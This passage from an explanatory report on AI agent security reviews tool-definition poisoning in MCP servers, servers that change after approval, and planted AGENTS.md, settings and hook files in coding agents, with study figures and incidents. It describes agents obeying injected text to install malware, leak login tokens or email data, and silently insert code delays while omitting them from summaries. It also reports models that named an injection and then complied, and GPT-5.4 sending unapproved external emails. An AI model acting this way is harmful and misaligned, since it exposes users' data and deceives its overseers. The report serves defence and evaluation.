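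Part of the agreement among the nine may come from the experiment's design. For five frameworks, four of them among the nine, the researchers' own code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious version whenever names clashed, because those frameworks would otherwise fail or drop one of the tools. The pooled rates also hide differences for particular models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine setups.

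Finished applications seem to differ more than frameworks do. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four poisoning attacks on seven applications in November 2025. All four worked fully on Cursor, while Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code each blocked three and partly blocked the fourth. Five of the seven applications did not check tool definitions.

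Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because Cursor ran with its default mix of models while several of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They themselves say the model was the reason three applications refused to read private files. Still, an application controls which files an agent can open and what the user sees before approving a call. A comparison that gave every framework the same benign tools and prompts would miss much of this. Claude Desktop and Cline, for example, showed every argument in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

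### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues argued that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which let users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes tested. The weights stayed the same, so they can't explain the increase.

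The evidence on size is much weaker. With reasoning on, the success rate did not rise steadily as the models got larger. It was 41.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1 percent for the 14-billion one, 58.5 percent for the 32-billion one and 50.6 percent for the largest, which has 235 billion.

The 2026 results differ by provider:

| Provider | Attack success rate in the 2026 study |
|---|---|
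| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Fable 5: 0.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 12.4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral's newest and largest model was the easiest of its three to attack. A general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable cannot explain both results. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much effort each provider puts into alignment training, though they did not measure that effort. They also did not repeat the comparison between reasoning turned on and off, so the Qwen3 result holds for those models, but it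 is unclear whether it holds for current ones.

Some models may have scored low because they had trained on similar attacks and learned to recognise them, without becoming better at resisting new ones. The scenarios came from published techniques, and Invariant Labs' examples had been public for more than a year by the July 2026 tests. The researchers list this possibility as a limitation.

Low scores could also reflect poor use of tools. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9 percent, but scored 3.6 percent in the 2026 study. That study did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack. If R1 seldom managed to call tools in this setup, its low score would not show that it resists attacks.

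### Models that name the attack and then comply

The attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in ten of 527 scored runs. In four of them, the model wrote that the tool description contained a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but Li and Gao had seen the same behavior a year earlier in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which noted the abnormal instructions and stated that it was preferable to proceed.

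A written warning from a model is therefore poor evidence that the agent has stopped. The host could still use such warnings by pausing all tool calls whenever the model reports a suspected injection.

The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that the connected servers are safe. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, citing the poisoned description, and the attack succeeded in eight. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in 453 runs but explained why in only 17 of them. In the rest, a user would have had no sign that one of the servers was hostile.

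### Whether agents can ever be immune

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that training will not soon solve the problem, even though attacks on the best models succeed less than 2 percent of the time. Whether an instruction is harmful often depends on facts that the agent cannot check. For example, a booking tool's definition might require the customer's account number. The tool might need the number to make the booking, or a thief might have written the definition to steal it.

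Their formal argument rests on two situations that look identical to the agent after it has verified everything it can. The action is appropriate in the first but harmful in the second, where an attacker has created the same appearance. Since the agent has the same information in both situations, it must act with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore wrongly holds back in the honest case with probability 1 − q and wrongly acts in the dishonest case with probability q. These error rates add up to 1, so no amount of training can make both small.

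The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify in a given deployment. The agent can tell some pairs apart by asking the user, checking a company record or verifying a signature. A signature would prove which supplier wrote the sentence about the account number, but not that the supplier needs the number. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also predict, but do not prove, that unresolvable cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

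Their experiments used emails instead of tool definitions. An assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was permitted to read email but not to send it. Prepared attack emails made it send something in 0.67 percent of cases. The researchers then let another model, which could see the assistant's system prompt, write new emails and revise them after each failure. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacking model succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli used a fixed set of attacks, so Fable 5's 0.4 percent does not show how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text.

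Training a model against known attacks can even make it more vulnerable to others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, the original model sent an unauthorised reply in 54.0 percent of cases and SecAlign in 88.2 percent. They suggest that SecAlign may have learned to resist familiar wording patterns, which these emails did not contain.

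A clear rule in the specification did help in a simpler test with no attacker. GPT-5.4 went beyond its permission for an internal task and sent an unapproved external email in 34 percent of scenarios. When the user had also said that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 65 to 12 percent for GPT-5.2. The property firm's sentence about asking before sending is worth having, although this test did not measure how well it would work against a poisoned definition.

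### Scanning definitions before the model reads them

A host could also inspect each definition when a server first connects. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. The wording check caught all 20. The other 25 attacks used either a channel outside the description or text that the patterns did not cover. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that legitimately told the model to use a neighbouring tool instead.

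The scanner's usefulness depends on how rare poisoning is. If 100 of 100,000 definitions were poisoned and the same rates applied, the scanner would catch about 44 of them and raise about 7,200 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 160 would be real. A registry could not review that many alarms. The property firm has only three tools and would do better to have someone read the full definitions.

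Other detectors have had mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner in its offline mode, which uses fixed rules and no language model. The scanner flagged 15.9 percent of tampered sessions and 16.3 percent of harmless ones, so its alarms were essentially useless for telling them apart. The test was partly unfair because some attacks changed only the server's code, leaving nothing in the definitions for the scanner to find.

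By contrast, *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found that trained text classifiers detected malicious descriptions very well. No single feature identified these descriptions, and the classifiers had to use the whole text. That would explain why fixed rules do badly. But a classifier may do much worse on attacks unlike its training examples. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection classifiers on emails that made false claims of authority without typical attack wording. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

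### How common poisoned definitions are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common tool poisoning is. The most direct attempt to measure it is *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and flagged 47 of them, or 11 percent, for tool poisoning.

The true share is probably lower. Padilla's category also includes tools that imitate others and definitions that change without notice during a session, and an honest developer's update could be counted as such a change. The audit relied on rules of thumb whose error rate Padilla has not yet measured. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds by hand, but none of the three described in detail is a poisoned definition. The audit could not reach servers that run on users' own computers, and these may be most servers.

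Hasan and others found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 open-source servers, according to Huang and colleagues. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned a far larger collection, but the published check of the scanner's accuracy does not cover tool poisoning.

A manual check in *MalTool* (2026) gives reason to doubt all such counts. Two researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 real tools, chosen at random from those that a combination of scanners had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behaviour. By the rule of three, this suggests that fewer than about 1.5 percent of the tools flagged in that study were openly malicious. The check did not cover poisoned tools that the scanners missed.

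## Tool definitions and servers that change after approval

A scan or a careful reading checks a tool only as it is at the time. Suppose the property firm's manager reads all three tool definitions in March, finds nothing wrong and approves the mail supplier's server. In June the host fetches the tool list again, and the model reads whatever the server now sends. Any harmful change the supplier has made since March is called a rug pull.

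Programmers have long known a similar flaw, in which a program checks a file, someone swaps the file, and the program then uses the new one. The time between the check and the use is often a fraction of a second in that case, whereas an agent's user may approve a server once and rely on it for a year.

The manager also approved less than she may think. She read a text, but the harm a call can do depends on the code that carries it out, where that code runs and who controls it. Any of these can change without the others:

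| What changes | What stays the same | In the firm's case | Does the tool list look different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | The tool's name, and perhaps its code | The supplier rewrites the text for `send_mail` | Yes |
| The code | The definition | `send_mail` starts to keep a copy of each email | No |
| The address | The server's name | The name now leads to another company's computer | Only if the new server sends different text |
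| The owner | Everything, at first | The supplier sells the connector, or a thief gets its password | Not until the new owner edits something |

### A new description

A new description changes S, the specification, so earlier tests of the agent no longer cover it. Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions published on npm. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent, leaving fewer than half unchanged. The main changes were rewritten descriptions and added tools. Descriptions also got longer on average, which gives reviewers more to read.

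There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a supplier rewriting an approved tool description to attack its users. In a census of the official MCP registry, Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for openly poisoned definitions and found none, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories. It also looked for known patterns on a single date, so it could have missed disguised instructions or ones that a server sent temporarily.

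Tool changes made without malicious intent can also harm agents' performance. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 tasks across 123 servers, before and after the tools were altered. Old versions of real servers often no longer ran, so the researchers had a language model edit the servers' code, using 11 kinds of edit drawn from real servers' histories. Task performance fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the harm, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference.

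If a firm keeps the old definitions and ignores updates, the server's code may still change. The model, following the old definitions, would then fill in fields that the server no longer accepts.

### New code behind the same description

In September 2025 a developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also places the change in version 1.0.16.

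The model read the same definition, wrote the same call and got the same report of success as before. In the notation used earlier, W, S, x and y were unchanged, and only the effect of y on the world was different. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have leaked just as much, because the package contained no injection.

Koi's account of the damage is probably exaggerated. Koi, which sells a product that detects changes like this one, wrote that the package had built up trust over months and was downloaded 1,500 times a week. It guessed that some 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September, and that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in all. If these dates are right, users had only two days to come to trust the package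 before the harmful version was released.

Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. So for most users the first approval was already a mistake, which they could have avoided by checking Postmark's documentation for its official tools. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

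### Testing what a tool does

A host could look for changed code by testing the tool's behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose doing this in three steps:

1. When the firm approves a tool, the host sends it a bank of test inputs, or probes, and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that always differ.
2. Before later use, the host repeats a secret random selection of m probes and gives each new response a score from 0 (same as before) to 1 (completely different).
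3. If the average score is above a set threshold, the host refuses to use the tool.

If a change affects a share φ of all inputs, at least one of m random probes will reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − φ)^m.

A set of 32 probes has about an 81 percent chance of revealing a change that affects one input in 20. The probes must be secret because a dishonest server that recognised them could answer them correctly and cheat on other inputs.

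Chen and colleagues also monitored 59 real tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks, keeping each server's version fixed. Seven tools still changed their responses, so fixing a server's version evidently does not fix everything its tools depend on. Three were weather tools whose owners had made routine content updates. Three more changed after a reinstall, because the servers' shared code accepted a range of versions of another component, and the newer version worded its error messages differently. The last tool recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and by day 55 its responses had nothing in common with the recorded ones. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

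In a trial with a working agent, some tools were replaced with versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values got into 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it. Two of the altered tools passed the check every time because none of the stored probes tested the part that had changed. The agent scored full marks for task success with and without the check, so a firm that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

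Probing would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the method compares only the tool's responses, and the hidden copy of the email never appeared in them. Testing `send_mail` is also awkward because each probe sends an email unless the firm has a safe test version of the mail system.

### A new address behind the same name

The settings for a server that runs on the user's own computer contain a name and the command that starts it, instead of a web address. Anyone who edits the command can make the name refer to a different program.

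Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) discovered in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor once tied a user's approval of an entry in a project's settings file to the entry's name alone. Programmers on the same project often share this file. After a user approved a harmless entry, anyone who could edit the file could replace the entry's command. Cursor would then run the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking again. The model played no part, since Cursor itself started the program.

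MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw as high severity, though an attacker first needed permission to edit the shared project or the user's files. In early August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. Cursor had released a corrected version on 29 July, 13 days after the researchers reported the flaw. Since then, any edit to the entry, even an added space, has triggered a new approval request.

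The same thing can happen to a server on the internet. Kraishan found 370 servers in the registry whose names had stayed the same while their addresses moved to a different host. Clients that have already installed such a server get no notice of the move through MCP. Kraishan does not accuse any of the 370 and thinks most of the moves were surely routine, as when a small company changes its hosting provider. But an attacker who had taken over a registry entry would leave the same record.

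### A new owner

A package can also change hands, by sale or theft, while its name, code and address stay the same. The closest public case involves Postman, a developer software company unrelated to Postmark. OSV (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of Postman's MCP server package as malicious and links to reports on Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025 using stolen publishing credentials. Postman still owned the package but had apparently lost control of what went into those three versions.

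This case is harder for users to detect than postmark-mcp, because the package really was Postman's and checking the publisher would have reassured them. An unannounced sale would be even harder to notice, since the new owner could wait months before making an edit.

### What the registry census measured

Kraishan's census, published in September 2026, is the broadest survey of how often servers change. It covers the whole official registry, the public directory where clients can look up servers, as of August 2026. The registry then held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest of them eleven months old.

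Only 8,900 of the servers had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1 percent (21 percent of the registry) had changed their description, packages or addresses at some point. Kraishan counts 40.6 percent of the 8,900 as silent changes, where every identifier stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. The 370 servers that moved to another host make up 4.2 percent of the 8,900.

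Any rewritten description counts as a "silent" change, even one with a corrected typing error, so the term does not imply malice. Rewritten descriptions account for most of the total.

The registry keeps a general description of each server, along with its packages and addresses, but not the tool definitions that a model reads. The mail supplier could completely rewrite the definition of `send_mail` without changing its registry entry, so the census cannot show how many servers changed the text that reaches the model. Liu and colleagues' figures are better evidence on that point, though they cover far fewer servers.

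Half of the servers that changed first did so within a day of publication. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. This conclusion is too strong, because the registry records when a developer published each version, not when anyone installed it. Many of these early changes were probably developers fixing mistakes in a first release before they had any users. The median server in the scanned group had one GitHub star, so much of the census describes projects that hardly anyone has noticed.

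### Why an odds ratio of 2.96 does not show malice

Kraishan also found that weaknesses in the code were more common among servers with silent changes. Among 6,699 servers with several versions and readable code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with those without one (95 percent confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. If 8 percent of the servers without silent changes had a high-severity finding (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.08 / 0.92, or 0.087. Multiplying by 2.96 gives the odds for the changed servers, 0.257, which is a probability of about 20 percent. The changed servers would be roughly two and a half times as likely to have such a finding, but about four in five would have none.

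The findings also suggest carelessness more than malice. Most of the high-severity ones were servers open to connections from anyone, a mistake careless developers make. Someone who wanted to steal email would not need to leave the server open to strangers too. The scanner was often wrong. When Kraishan checked 294 findings of all kinds by hand, only 56 percent were real, though 71 percent of the open-server findings were.

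The odds ratio is also not adjusted for a project's age or size. Elsewhere in the census, older servers and those with more code had more findings. Older servers have also had more time to change, so age alone could produce part of the association. Kraishan attributes both frequent changes and weak code to disorganised development. If that is right, repeated changes to a server's description are a reason to look more closely at its code, but they are weak evidence of its owner's intentions.

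### What the July 2026 release changed

MCP's rules on tool lists changed on 28 July 2026. Before then, servers announced new tools over an open connection, or clients fetched the list again. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed expiry times because many clients and servers had trouble keeping such connections open. The project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents the change as a way to avoid unnecessary fetching, so the motive was efficiency rather than security.

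Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the relevant part of the new specification, requires each server to send a lifetime along with its tool list. The client may treat its copy as fresh as long as

current time < time received + lifetime.

Once the lifetime expires, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. The lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before it expires. Clients can still ask for change notices, which immediately invalidate the stored copy. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), so these rules will stay in force for some months.

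Suppose the mail supplier sets a lifetime of 24 hours and the firm's host fetches the tool list at 9:00 on Monday. At 9:05 someone at the supplier adds a harmful sentence to the definition of `send_mail`. Without a change notice, the firm's agent keeps using the clean copy until Tuesday morning and then picks up the harmful one. If the supplier finds and removes the sentence at 9:10 on Tuesday, the harmful copy can stay in use at the firm until Wednesday, so the expiry time delays the repair about as long as it delayed the attack.

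The length of such delays depends on the software. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the guide for the official Python toolkit, gives a default cache lifetime of zero, so clients store nothing unless the server's developer chooses otherwise. With this default, a changed definition reaches the agent the next time the host asks for the list. The toolkit caps every lifetime at 24 hours.

A server can also label its list "public", which allows a shared gateway to give one stored copy to many users. If that copy contains a harmful definition, everyone behind the gateway can receive it, and they may keep receiving it for a while after the supplier corrects the original.

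The caching rules do not close the gap between approval and use, because they do not require the client to compare a new tool list with the one the user approved, or to ask the user again. A longer cache lifetime delays new text, but the text still arrives without review. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists two smaller changes that may help a host make the comparison itself. Servers should now return their tools in the same order each time, and the list no longer varies from one connection to the next. Reordering will therefore cause fewer false alarms, though a server can still send different lists to different users.

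### The cost of an alert on every change

The obvious remedy is to ask the user about every change, as Cursor now does for its settings. This is reasonable for the property firm, which has three tools, but at a larger company, reviewing every change soon takes a lot of time.

Kraishan counted 16,627 changes among the 8,900 servers with several versions, or about 1.9 per server in at most eleven months. This average is somewhat misleading because a few servers change constantly, and one had published 1,159 versions. At that rate, a company that used 200 such servers would receive about 370 alerts in the same period, more than one every working day. Changes to tool definitions would add more. If one change in 1,000 were hostile, which is a guess and may well be too high, the company would see a real attack about once every two and a half years. The people handling the alerts would probably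 have started approving them unread long before then.

Kraishan recommends asking for fresh consent when a server moves to a different host. At the rate in the census, the company with 200 servers would get about ten alerts instead of 370, and someone could investigate each one properly. But a host-change alert would not have caught postmark-mcp, which changed only its code. An alert on every new version would have caught it, after 15 false alarms in two days.

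## Instruction files, settings and skills that agents load

Coding agents, which write and run programs on their user's computer, take instructions and settings from ordinary files, so anyone who can put a file in the right folder can change how the agent behaves. A tool supplier, by contrast, can change an agent only through a server that somebody has connected. The model reads some of these files as guidance and may decline to follow them. The host program applies others directly without passing them to the model, often before the model has received any input, so training the model to resist such instructions cannot stop them from taking effect.

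### What a coding agent loads at start-up

Suppose Priya, a programmer at the company that builds the property firm's email assistant, copies a stranger's project from GitHub and starts a coding agent in its folder. The agent may load four kinds of file:

- instruction files, such as the AGENTS.md that Codex and Cursor read or the CLAUDE.md that Anthropic's Claude Code reads;
- settings files, which can let the agent use certain tools without asking, or name commands ("hooks") that the host runs at set moments, such as the start of a session;
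- a list of MCP servers, often with the command that starts each one on Priya's computer;
- skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task.

All four can come with the project, in which case a stranger wrote them. An attacker who can change only the project's files affects only work in that folder. The files can also sit in Priya's home folder, where a change affects every project she opens.

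The formats are also converging. Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). A single planted AGENTS.md file can now reach users of both Codex and Claude Code.

Skills are harder to test than instruction files and settings because the agent loads them only for matching tasks. If one request in 200 calls for a certain skill, a test of 1,000 requests will use it about five times. Even if all five runs are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

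### When the agent asks, and when it asks again

Most coding agents begin by asking whether the user trusts the folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Claude Code shows a similar dialog and saves the answer for each folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. Because the answer applies to the folder, it also covers files added there later.

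| What the agent loads | Does it ask first? | Does a later edit bring a new question? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Codex and Claude Code ask about the folder, not the file | Apparently not, once the user has trusted the folder |
| Project settings | Claude Code asks about the folder and gives an extra warning for at least one dangerous setting | Apparently not in general, for the same reason |
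| List of MCP servers | Claude Code normally asks once per server | Claude Code remembers its answer; Cursor asks again after any edit |
| Skills | Snowflake's agent CoCo asks once per source | Apparently not, since the consent is given once |

Claude Code saves users' answers about whether to approve MCP servers. HostTracker's guide to these settings describes a command that clears the saved answers so that users can approve the servers again after a change, which suggests that Claude Code does not detect the change itself. Anthropic states that Claude Code also refreshes a server's tools automatically whenever the server announces new ones.

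Codex once had much the same flaw as Cursor's, described in the previous section. Check Point Research found that Codex trusted any entry in the server list without checking what it contained.

Some products are stricter when a user first opens a project. Snowflake, a data company, keeps hooks, MCP servers, project skills and AGENTS.md switched off in CoCo's desktop version until the user trusts the folder, though adding a folder to its Agent Manager counts as trusting it. The code editor Zed opens every project in a restricted mode, because a project's settings can cause the editor to install and start servers. Both designs protect a user who only wants to look at a stranger's project, but they don't help much if an attacker adds a file after the user has trusted the folder.

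### A planted file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack of this kind. The security company's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. Its researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody had knowingly put the file there, and the company could not establish how it had arrived.

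A website may have put the instruction file in Priya's Downloads folder. Browsers let a web page save a file there and choose its name. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they have no such check for plain text. An agent that starts in the folder then reads the file as instructions. Priya might start an agent there without thinking about the risk, for example to sort her downloads.

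When the technology news site BleepingComputer tried Forever Security's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, and Brave asked the user before saving it (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The company's description of the delivery as silent is therefore a slight exaggeration.

The researchers ran the planted file unchanged on an isolated virtual machine. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. The attacker's code ran in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

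Codex uses the same settings in every folder, so once they were changed, it would run the attacker's command each time it started, even in an unrelated project. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would remove the instructions but leave the changed settings in place.

Weizman and Samet also wrote their own CLAUDE.md to test Claude Code. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed its settings so that its requests to Anthropic's model went to the researchers' server instead. Each request carries the user's login token, which an attacker could use to take over the account. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the two percentages don't directly compare the products because the tests used different files with different aims.

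A 50 percent success rate is also more serious when the change lasts, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If sessions in the folder were independent, the attacker would have an 87.5 percent chance of changing the settings at least once in three sessions. Real sessions are not independent, since a model that refuses a file once may well refuse it again.

It is unclear how many people are exposed. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder, but its customers are companies, so one careless employee at each could account for this figure. Forever Security also sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick points out. It has good evidence that the attack works but little evidence of how often anyone has tried it, since it found the planted file on one customer's machine.

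### Is there anything to patch?

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. As of 2 November 2026, anoni.net had found no public response from either company to the research (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026).

The makers bear more responsibility than this argument implies. They could refuse to give the Downloads folder lasting trust. Claude Code already has a similar rule for the home folder: when a user starts it directly there, it keeps the trust answer for that session only. The makers could also have the host reject any edit the model makes to the host's own settings unless the user confirms it. Neither change would stop agents from following project guidance, the feature Forever Security wants to leave alone.

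In the NVIDIA red team demonstration mentioned earlier, an AGENTS.md file led Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs, ignore what the user had asked for and leave the change out of its summaries, according to daily.dev. OpenAI replied that this was not much worse than any compromised library. That reply fits the Downloads case less well, because there the attacker starts with only a text file and can run code only if the agent obeys it.

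An attack on an instruction file can also work without malicious software. Prompt Security showed that the editor VS Code loads a project's AGENTS.md automatically, and that a harmless-looking one could lead the agent to email internal data outside the organisation. The agent only needs permission to use its ordinary email tool, so a virus scanner would have no malicious program to detect.

### Settings that work without the model

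For an instruction file to do harm, the agent must load it, the model must comply, and the host must permit the resulting action:

P(harm) = P(loaded) × P(model complies | loaded) × P(host permits | model complies).

Training lowers the middle term. A hook or a server's start-up command has no middle term, because the host acts on it directly:

P(harm) = P(loaded) × P(host obeys | loaded).

In the notation of the first section, the host acts on part of S without waiting for any y, so using a more resistant model does not improve safety in this case.

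Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 security report, demonstrated this on four coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A stranger's project can include a list of MCP servers and settings that approve them in advance. When the user accepts the folder trust prompt, the agent starts the servers as ordinary programs with all the user's rights, so they can read login keys and other projects' source code anywhere on the computer. In all four products "trust" is the default answer, so pressing Enter once starts the servers.

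The prompts differ in how much they tell the user:

| Agent | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog included a warning that a project's server list could run code, and an option to trust the folder with the servers switched off. By the time Adversa AI tested it, users were asked only, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?"

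Anthropic declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. It told Adversa AI that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's entire configuration and to anything the host runs afterwards. This is partly reasonable, because a programmer who trusts a project usually runs its code soon anyway. But programmers also open unfamiliar projects to find out whether they should trust them, and some will start a coding agent to help them decide. Priya might ask the agent to check a project for malicious code after the project's own server has already started.

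Adversa AI's better argument is that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. A project's settings can also ask Claude Code to approve all use of its built-in tools, in which case it displays a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default. Starting a stranger's program is at least as dangerous, yet Claude Code showed no such warning for it. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces, and that an extra layer of defence on one doesn't show that the other lacks a boundary.

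### Closing one route can leave the other open

Anthropic had already fixed three related flaws in Claude Code, which Adversa AI sets out in order:

- In October 2025 it corrected a flaw that Check Point Research had reported, in which a project's MCP servers started before the user had answered the trust dialog. They now wait for the answer.
- In January 2026 it stopped project settings from redirecting the agent's requests, and the credentials in them, to an attacker's server.
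- In March 2026 it stopped a project setting from skipping the trust dialog.

Each fix addressed the particular setting that had been reported. Adversa AI wants Anthropic to review, as a group, all project settings that can expand what the agent may run, which would be a more efficient way to find the next setting that needs fixing.

The two routes can also combine. Since the January fix, a project file can no longer redirect Claude Code's requests by itself. Nine months later, Forever Security's test got the same result by using an instruction file to persuade the model to make the change, which the host accepted.

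Checking a project before the user trusts it can fail for a similar reason. In a later attack that Adversa AI calls SymJack, the dangerous settings are not yet in place when the user copies the project. The agent writes them after the trust prompt, during what looks like an ordinary file copy.

Some of the settings that matter belong to other programs. Git, which most developers use to track changes to their code, keeps settings in each project, and some of these can name a program to run. Coding agents call Git in the background to learn about a project. In September 2026 the security firm Manifold Security showed that such a call can start an attacker's program, as Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports. The attack works only if someone shares the project as a copied folder, for example in a zip file, because the usual Git download does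 not include those settings. Manifold Security advises agent makers to override the risky settings in every background call.

### Runs with nobody to ask

Many companies run coding agents automatically, for instance to review each proposed change to a project. Nobody is present during these runs to answer a trust question, so Claude Code doesn't show one. An August 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation states that trust checks are off in non-interactive runs, and HostTracker's guide confirms that these runs load a project's servers without approval.

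Adversa AI tried this on its own test project. Seconds after the automatic run began, the project's server had sent out every environment variable on the machine, including a secret the researchers had planted. Environment variables often hold passwords and keys for other services. On a public project, a stranger could get the same result by proposing a change, if the company lets the agent run on the change before anyone has read it.

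Codex has a comparable weakness with text instructions. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) found that Codex, in its non-interactive mode, acted on malicious instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before turning to the user's request. The model could in principle have refused, which was not possible with the Claude Code servers.

The damage can extend well beyond one programmer's machine. If the email assistant's developer stores its release key where the automatic run can read it, a thief could use the key to publish a new base prompt to all 400 customers. Adversa AI recommends keeping such keys off any machine that runs an agent on strangers' code, and having a person review every change to a project's server list before the agent runs.

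### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the cases so far are demonstrations, but attackers have also used settings files. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file for code editors, distributed in a folder named as a coding challenge. When the user opens the folder, the editor processes the file, and the file's commands download and run more code. Security products failed to detect it for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. An AI tool on the service then flagged the file because of what its settings would do, and Google linked it to a hacking group it was already tracking.

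Miasma, a worm that spreads through code repositories, uses both routes. Its published code can add hooks that run a program in 13 coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. For Cursor, it relies on text that persuades the model to run the same program. The program steals credentials and uses them to copy the worm into more repositories. A better-trained model would not protect users of those 13 agents from the hooks.

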